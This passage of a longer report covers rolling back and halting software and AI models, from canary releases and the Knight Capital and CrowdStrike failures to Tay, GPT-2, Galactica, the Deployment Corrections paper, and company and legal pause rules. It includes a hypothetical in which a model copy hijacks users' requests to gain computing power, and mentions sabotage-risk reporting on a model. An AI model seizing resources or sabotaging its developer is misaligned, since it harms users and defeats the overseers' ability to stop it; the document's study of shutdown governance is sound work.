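Another method is to run two complete copies of the production system, usually called blue and green. Green serves users while engineers install the new version on blue. They then redirect traffic to blue, and if the new version fails, they switch back to green. This makes a rollback very fast, but the company needs twice as many machines. If engineers move all the traffic at once, any new fault reaches every user. They can avoid this by moving traffic to blue gradually, as in a canary release.

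### Automatic rollback and error budgets

A company can automate the decision to roll back. A program compares the canary's error rate with the control group's, and if the difference exceeds a limit, it stops the release and reinstalls the old version. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system that does this analysis for teams across Google. Depending on the result, a team's release process may continue, roll back or alert a person.

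Google's general rule is to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Looking for the cause first leaves users with the faulty version in the meantime. The rule works best when rolling back is easy and the old version is known to be safe.

Google also limits a service's total failures and calls this limit an error budget. If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, its budget is the remaining 0.1%. In Thurgood's example, a game that receives 1 million requests in four weeks may fail to answer 1,000 of them. If it fails more than that, the team must halt all changes and releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation or what the team must do, the chief technology officer decides.

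An error budget can also measure how much a canary limits the damage from a faulty release. With steady traffic and no other errors, a full release that fails 20% of requests would use up this four-week budget in about 3.4 hours. The same fault in a canary serving 5% of traffic would take about 67 hours to do so.

This is a preauthorized trigger, but it stops only new changes, so users keep their existing service. Even so, Google has found it hard to apply strictly. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledged that if one outage used up a whole month's budget, a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable", and advised teams to at least release far less often. Under a policy Google Cloud describes elsewhere, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

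### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out its findings on the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

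The fault was in Power Peg, an old part of the program that sent orders to the market. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once the full order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the function that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if it had been run.

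In July 2012 Knight prepared to replace Power Peg with code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying that flag would now activate the new code. Technicians began copying the new code to the servers in stages on 27 July. They missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check their work. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake because the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, and no customer orders for it arrived before then.

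When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. While the system kept trading, Knight's staff searched for the cause and removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. This made the problem worse because the old code was harmless only when no orders carried the flag. Incoming orders still carried it, so Power Peg was activated on those servers too.

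Knight could have stopped the orders, whatever their cause, by disconnecting the system from the market, but it had no procedure for doing so when the system behaved abnormally. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening an hour and a half later, staff had also received 97 automated emails about a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

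The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When it stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company released new program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent customers configuration files that described new patterns of attack. It designed these files for speed and did not release them in stages.

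At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows computers. It reverted the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had by then affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to program code released in February. The company had defined a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Tests did not reveal the mismatch because they used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never had to read the missing value. The four sets of these rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also had a wildcard in that field,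 and they worked. The July file was the first to require a real comparison there. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

The four successful releases were therefore no evidence that the 21st field worked, however many computers had received them. A canary release of the July file would very probably have exposed the fault at once, because a computer with the file crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine notification. A few dozen machines would probably have been enough. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these files after the incident.

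CrowdStrike reverted the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. A computer that had crashed needed to restart and stay online long enough to download the corrected version. CrowdStrike advised customers to use a wired network, because it connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. By 24 July, more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running the software were back online. By 29 July, more than a week after the release, the figure was about 99%.

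### Data that a rollback does not restore

Suppose a shop installs a new billing program that charges some customers twice. Rolling back the program prevents more double charges, but those already made remain in the shop's database and on the customers' bank statements. Restoring the database from a backup made before the release would erase every genuine order since then and would not return the customers' money. The shop therefore has to find the duplicate charges and refund each one.

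The old version of a program may also be unable to read data written by the new one. If the new version stores a customer's name in two fields and deletes the single field that the old version used, the old version will fail after a rollback. Engineers can avoid this by changing the database in steps. They add the new fields, keep the old one up to date, and delete it only when they no longer expect to roll back.

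A canary limits how many requests fail, but it may not limit damage to data. Google warns that the canary and the control group may share a database, in which case a faulty canary can affect users who never received the new version. For instance, a version that handles 5% of requests could corrupt a price list that every customer uses.

Some of CrowdStrike's customers could restore programs and data together on computers running in a cloud data centre, by returning the whole disk to a copy saved before 04:09 on 19 July. This discarded anything saved after the copy was made. CrowdStrike also described a slower method that kept this data, in which staff connected the disk to another computer and deleted the faulty file.

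### When engineers repair forward

Engineers sometimes release a new version that fixes the fault instead of returning to an earlier one, which they call repairing or rolling forward. Users usually wait longer for this than for a rollback, because someone has to find the cause, write a correction and release it during the outage. But it may be the better choice if the earlier version cannot read the current data, or if going back would bring back a security hole that the faulty version fixed. It is necessary when every available earlier version has the same fault.

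Google's engineers can limit the risk of a hurried repair by rebuilding the faulty release from its original revision and adding only the correction, a method they call cherry picking. The repaired version contains no other changes made since the release.

CrowdStrike used both approaches. It reverted the configuration file to stop the crashes, but the mismatch that had been in its program since February remained. Going back to an earlier version of the program would have removed the new detection feature. The company instead blocked any new file that would make the program read the 21st value, and corrected the program itself. It planned to release the correction for all affected versions by 9 August, three weeks after the crashes.

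## The first AI withdrawals and the first plans for stopping a model, 2016 to 2023

Companies withdrew AI models years before any of them had written down when and how they would do so. These early cases show which parts of a release a company could take back, although the models were weak by current standards and few businesses depended on them. Companies have since replaced the pause rules they wrote in 2023, but they still use some of the ideas in them.

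### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked.

Taking Tay offline stopped new messages, and Microsoft could delete the old ones from the account, but people had already copied them and newspapers had reported them. Microsoft also accidentally undid the shutdown on 30 March by putting the bot back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted messages about drugs before the company took it down again.

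### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. The company called its decision an experiment and was not sure the decision was right.

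OpenAI then released larger versions in steps: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the pauses between steps as time to study risks and benefits. Unlike engineers running a canary release, OpenAI published the weights of a different model at each step for anyone to download. In August OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that misuse of the 774-million version could still change its plan for the largest one. If it had found such misuse, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model, but people would have kept the smaller ones they had already downloaded.

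Holding back the model gained limited time. OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce its work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had. By November other developers had released larger models.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported the results of the nine-month experiment. Respondents to a Cornell University survey rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another research group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

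Since nobody could recall the weights, detecting machine-written text became more important. OpenAI's detector detected about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a practical system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts would flag 50,000 out of every million.

OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" before the final release. This finding is weak evidence of safety because people could download the models and run them on their own computers, where OpenAI kept no record of their requests. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

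### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on papers and other scientific material, with a public website where anyone could try it. Meta advertised that it could summarise papers and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon showed that it invented references and produced confident-sounding nonsense, including an article about bears in space. Meta took down the website on 17 November, after three days. In *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it".

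Meta said it had "paused the demo for now", in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. It did not bring the Galactica demo back, so the pause was in effect a withdrawal, but only of the website, because Meta had also published the model's weights. In July 2026 people could still download the largest version, and Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page listed 701 downloads in the previous month.

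Meta was more cautious with its next model, Llama, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, VentureBeat reported, someone posted a link to the weights on the web forum 4chan. Meta could not retrieve the leaked copies, though it could still reject new applicants.

### Deployment Corrections

*Deployment Corrections*, published by O'Brien, Ee and Williams on 30 September 2023, set out a general plan for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and adapted practices from cybersecurity. They sorted the possible measures into five groups.

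| Measure | Examples | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block some users, or admit only those on an approved list | Approved users keep the full model |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of prompts or outputs per hour | Everyone keeps the model, but can use it less |
| Restricting capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop customers from retraining the model | The remaining features |
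| Restricting uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut access to outside tools | The permitted uses |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut power to its servers or destroy it | Nothing, unless the developer offers a substitute |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, which makes AI agents practical for the first time. Some users then run a campaign to destabilise a government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another case, attackers can defeat the model's filters and might also break into the accounts of approved customers, so the company removes access for everyone.

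### The four stages of a response

In the first stage, **preparation**, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers and decides who may act. A trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving this work to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks around the clock.

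During **monitoring and analysis**, the company keeps testing the released model, checks how people use it and collects reports from outsiders. Staff separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless activity, such as approved security tests. If the triggers are too sensitive, the company may shut down the model unnecessarily.

In **execution**, the company first contains the incident and then addresses its cause. Closing one user's account may be enough to contain misuse, but if the user has already circulated a pathogen design, the company can only try to prevent further cases. It may then have to retrain the model and check that the repair has not created new faults. It should also tell governments, as well as competitors whose models may have the same problem.

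In the last stage, **recovery**, the company decides whether to restore the model. O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe, with outside testing if possible. They separately list a ban on release until an independent review approves it. The company should also investigate why its earlier checks missed the problem.

### Agreeing fallbacks with customers

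A model becomes harder to shut down as more businesses build on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and Galactica before other products had come to depend on them. Companies may hesitate longer before withdrawing a model that runs inside many other services.

The paper therefore advises developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers before an incident. A safety-critical customer could keep restricted access, return to an earlier model, or switch to ordinary software or human staff. The contract should require the customer to have such a plan and should allow the developer to restrict the model. Guarantees of uninterrupted service should make an exception for emergencies, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

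These agreements reduce the harm from a shutdown only if the fallback works. The authors warn that customers may build poor fallbacks despite the contract. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they say it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

### Emergency shutdown without the chief executive

O'Brien and colleagues compare an emergency shutdown of a model with the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor and with the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. They also describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line, and their third hypothetical case gives similar authority to a security team. They do not recommend a particular division of authority.

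In this case, about 15% of a model's responses from 1 to 2 a.m. have nothing to do with users' requests. The company has set an automatic trigger that cuts off most users once 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory. But only about one in ten faulty responses reaches a person who can mark it, because the rest go to other software. If the 3% is a share of all responses, the marked share cannot exceed about 1.5% (15% × 1/10) in the first hour. It can reach 3% only when about 30% of responses are faulty, which happens during the next hour.

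After the trigger fires, a few essential customers keep access and still receive faulty responses. By 5 a.m. the security team concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and orders a full shutdown. The team later finds that one running copy of the model caused the fault by hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. The company cancels further training and does not bring back earlier models until it knows whether they could do the same.

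### Why the plan excludes open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues say that their plan does not apply to open-weight models, for which most of these restrictions would be unenforceable. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights. Meta could have applied every measure in the table to Galactica's website, but none would have affected downloaded copies.

The appendix says that cloud companies could provide a partial remedy by identifying customers who run a dangerous model and shutting down their machines. Because most large-scale use of AI models takes place in these companies' data centres, this might stop a service with millions of users, but not someone running a small model at home.

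The paper offers a plan and invented examples but does not test whether a company could carry out the plan. Companies were slow to publish their own plans. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release.

### Anthropic's first pause rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first published commitment by a major developer to pause under stated conditions. It covered catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

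The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set the precautions a model required according to its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines or textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. The company would test for the next level whenever the effective compute used in training grew fourfold, and at least every three months.

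Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if a model reached a level before the precautions for that level were ready. Models that had already passed their tests would stay available to customers. If Anthropic found that a model already on sale had crossed a threshold, it would stop adding customers and look for serious risks in existing uses, but it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model.

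Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and appointed a responsible scaling officer to oversee the policy. Its board could change the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to appoint most of its directors. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development threatening an imminent catastrophe. It gave no outside body the power to order a pause. The policy had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

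### OpenAI's draft framework

OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The company would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's autonomy. It would run its tests at least once for every doubling of effective compute during training.

The limits applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every area, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. The draft still allowed work to make a model safer if it rated critical.

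An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the test results and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appointed, would decide and could reject the group's advice. The board could reverse that decision, which mattered most when the chief executive wanted to go ahead against the group's advice.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A month before OpenAI published the draft, its board had tried to use its authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, and investors could not vote for its directors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

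The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

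The dispute is only indirect evidence about shutdown authority, because the directors did not order anyone to stop a model. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They also gave staff very little explanation. Employees might accept a pause after a model failed a published test more readily than they accepted the removal of their chief executive. But if most of them refused, a board would struggle to enforce a long pause, and a competitor could hire them to continue the work.

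## The Seoul commitments and company rules on halting, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their 2023 pause rules on their own. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to common terms, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

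### What the companies promised

Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes a threshold as the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and take advice from outsiders it trusts, including its home government where appropriate. It may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

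How a company defines its threshold determines whether filters can keep a model below it. If the threshold is the ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, a model with that ability crosses it however well the company filters its answers. If the threshold is a certain chance that someone will actually misuse the model in this way, good filters can keep the same model below it.

When a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a process it has written in advance. It may continue to develop and release the model only if, by its own assessment, safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" only "in the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk that low.

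Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the companies' commitments to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But the commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons.

### Which companies signed

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that four more organisations, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, had joined by 7 February 2025.

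Three of the 20 companies are Chinese: Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also develop advanced models in China, did not sign.

### What the Seoul text leaves out

The text does not mention rollback. Companies agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", so a company may discover that a model already on sale has crossed a threshold. The text does not define "deploy", so the promise not to deploy such a model could mean that the company must withdraw it, or only that it must not release it in the first place. It is also unclear whether deployment includes internal use.

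The commitments also do not include keeping earlier versions of a model. A company that deleted its old checkpoints would not violate them, but if its current model proved faulty, it might have to choose between running that model and offering no service.

The Seoul commitments do not say who holds shutdown authority. Companies must assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry them out, but each company decides whether its chief executive, its board or a safety team has the power to stop a model. The commitments set up no outside body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them.

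### The rules companies wrote for themselves

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, collected the companies' rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The tables below use Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. For the other companies, they use the frameworks METR compared in December 2025, and later revisions may have changed the wording. A dash means that the answer cannot be determined from the clauses METR quotes on halting and safeguards.

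| Company | When it halts development | When it halts or reverses deployment | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delays a "highly capable" model in two situations that depend on its competitors | Same rule; no clause on reversing a release | No requirement |
| OpenAI | At its Critical threshold, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Does not release a model at its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Safety group may recommend "alternative deployment conditions" |
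| Google DeepMind | Continues if it judges the risk "acceptable" | Reviews the safety case before release and may revise it afterwards | Considers "the scope of the deployment" |
| Meta | "Stop development" at critical risk that it cannot mitigate | "Do not release" at high risk | At moderate risk, safeguards depend partly on "the release strategy" |
| Microsoft | "Pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Same rule | "Phased release, trusted users", where appropriate |
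| Amazon | – | "Will not deploy the model" until it has adequate safeguards | – |
| xAI | – | Releases a model only if it meets numerical limits on two tests | – |
| Zhipu AI | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

Most of these rules concern future decisions about whether to continue training or release a model. They cover models that customers already use in much less detail. Microsoft's promise to pause deployment could apply to such models, but it leaves unclear whether customers would return to an earlier version or lose access altogether.

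The rules also differ in how clearly they require a stop. Meta writes "Stop development". Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, so readers have to infer that it would otherwise stop. In one example, it could accept weaker security if the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

xAI's limits are the easiest to check. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These are clear triggers, but they are not necessarily strict ones. A model that lied in 49% of the cases on MASK would pass.

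| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers' risks | Delays a model on its own only while it has a "significant lead" |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or someone he designates | Board may reverse the decision | May adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
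| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | – | May accept security that matches that of similar models |
| Meta | A leadership team | – | Counts what its model would "uniquely" enable |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | – | – |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – |
| Zhipu AI | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

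The people who decide whether to stop a model nearly always also run the business that sells it. A company's board can usually overrule its executives under ordinary company law, but directors can't reverse a decision they don't know about. Anthropic's policy requires the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer to share each approved risk report promptly with the board and the Trust, so most of these reports reach the board after the executives have decided.

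A competitor's model can also weaken a company's rule that has no explicit exception for competitors. Meta counts what its model would "uniquely" enable, so a model might fall below the threshold because another company already offers the same dangerous ability. OpenAI's exception is explicit, and before using it the company must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

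### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Until February 2026 Anthropic had the most specific rollback rule in METR's comparison. It applied if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If these were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model and replace it" with one below the threshold, and restore the original once the safeguards were ready.

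Under the same version, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if it could not adequately protect them from theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic also promised to run exercises for emergencies, including a training pause and a sudden restriction of customers' access.

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, explain that the company dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. It kept its existing safeguards. Version 3.4 omits the promises to replace a released model and to run emergency exercises, though Anthropic may still do both.

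The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. Some of the stricter measures, including security strong enough to resist theft by state-backed hackers, are now only recommendations. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals.

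Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with highly capable models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay its own model until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

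"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI would have to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods each triple effective computing in a normal year, so it grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow as much in one year as it normally does in two, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

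To apply the second test, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not meet the test, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The condition is written in advance, but people could disagree for months about whether a model has met it.

Outside these two situations, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. In April 2026, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The earlier policy contained a preauthorized trigger, but under the current one the company mostly decides case by case.

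### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: it was harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little to require similar precautions of everyone, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Biology illustrates the difficulty with thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

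The company had the same problem with AI research. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later the new policy removed the junior-researcher threshold and kept only a higher one.

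Anthropic argues against pausing alone mainly because, if one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others use them.

Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one would have required expensive safeguards or a pause, so a company unsure it could afford either would benefit from interpreting its tests leniently.

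### The dispute over pausing alone

Critics replied that the pledge had been useful because breaking it would have harmed Anthropic. Williams and Freund think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have damaged its reputation and might have led governments to intervene. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. They expect a risk report that admits to high risk but defends the release to have much less effect.

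The two sides also disagree about how firm the original promise was. The policy's second version had widened the 2023 emergency exception to cover any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many readers had understood the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the same post replied that the original text had clearly presented the pledge as unconditional, which made the change "massive".

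Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and fall behind when it paused. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

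They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. For example, it could have required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, or committed a minimum number of staff to its safety goals. They also argued that if the company believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on the kind of risk. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so withholding one model prevents little harm if a competitor already offers an equally capable one with few safeguards. But if a model sabotages its own developer's research or attacks other companies' computers, pausing it prevents that damage even when competitors are careless, unless a competitor gains customers because of the pause and its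 model does the same.

The argument also depends on how far the competitor would get during the pause. A competitor would gain much less from a two-week pause to repair a known fault than from an indefinite stop while researchers look for safeguards that nobody has invented. The old pledge covered both. A company could commit firmly to short pauses and make long ones conditional on what its competitors do, but Anthropic's current policy does not distinguish between them.

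Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still opposed a general halt in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He nevertheless wanted companies to slow down, and proposed laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself. Although Anthropic had given up its obligation to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models on the day he published the essay, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

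Amodei argues that Anthropic can encourage better practices elsewhere by staying near the front, because competitors copy whatever attracts staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that the same strategy encourages everyone to build more powerful systems faster. He considers Anthropic's precautions inadequate, so he sees little benefit in others copying them. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence its competitors without leading.

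### Laws that require a framework

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they set thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, and review the risks before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

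Because a company must comply with its published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the framework requires a pause and the company continues anyway. But the law does not require the framework to include a commitment to pause. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The legal duty may apply to a document other than a company's safety policy. Anthropic addresses the California law in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Readers have to check which of the two documents contains a promise to know whether it has legal force.

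The California law also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives officials information about a model before its release, but the law does not require the company to get their permission to continue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish a framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later amended the law to follow California's approach more closely.

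The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Possible measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, so the code covers the period after release, which the Seoul text leaves unclear.

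Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other developers have to show it in another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The code also requires signatories to define, in measurable terms, at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached. For its most capable models, a company must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. These duties make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable only after seeing the test results, though it still makes the first judgement.

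| | What the company must do | Whether it must stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Only if its own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | The law relies on the company's framework |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Keep systemic risks acceptable | Yes, until it has made unacceptable risks acceptable |

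### The White House accord

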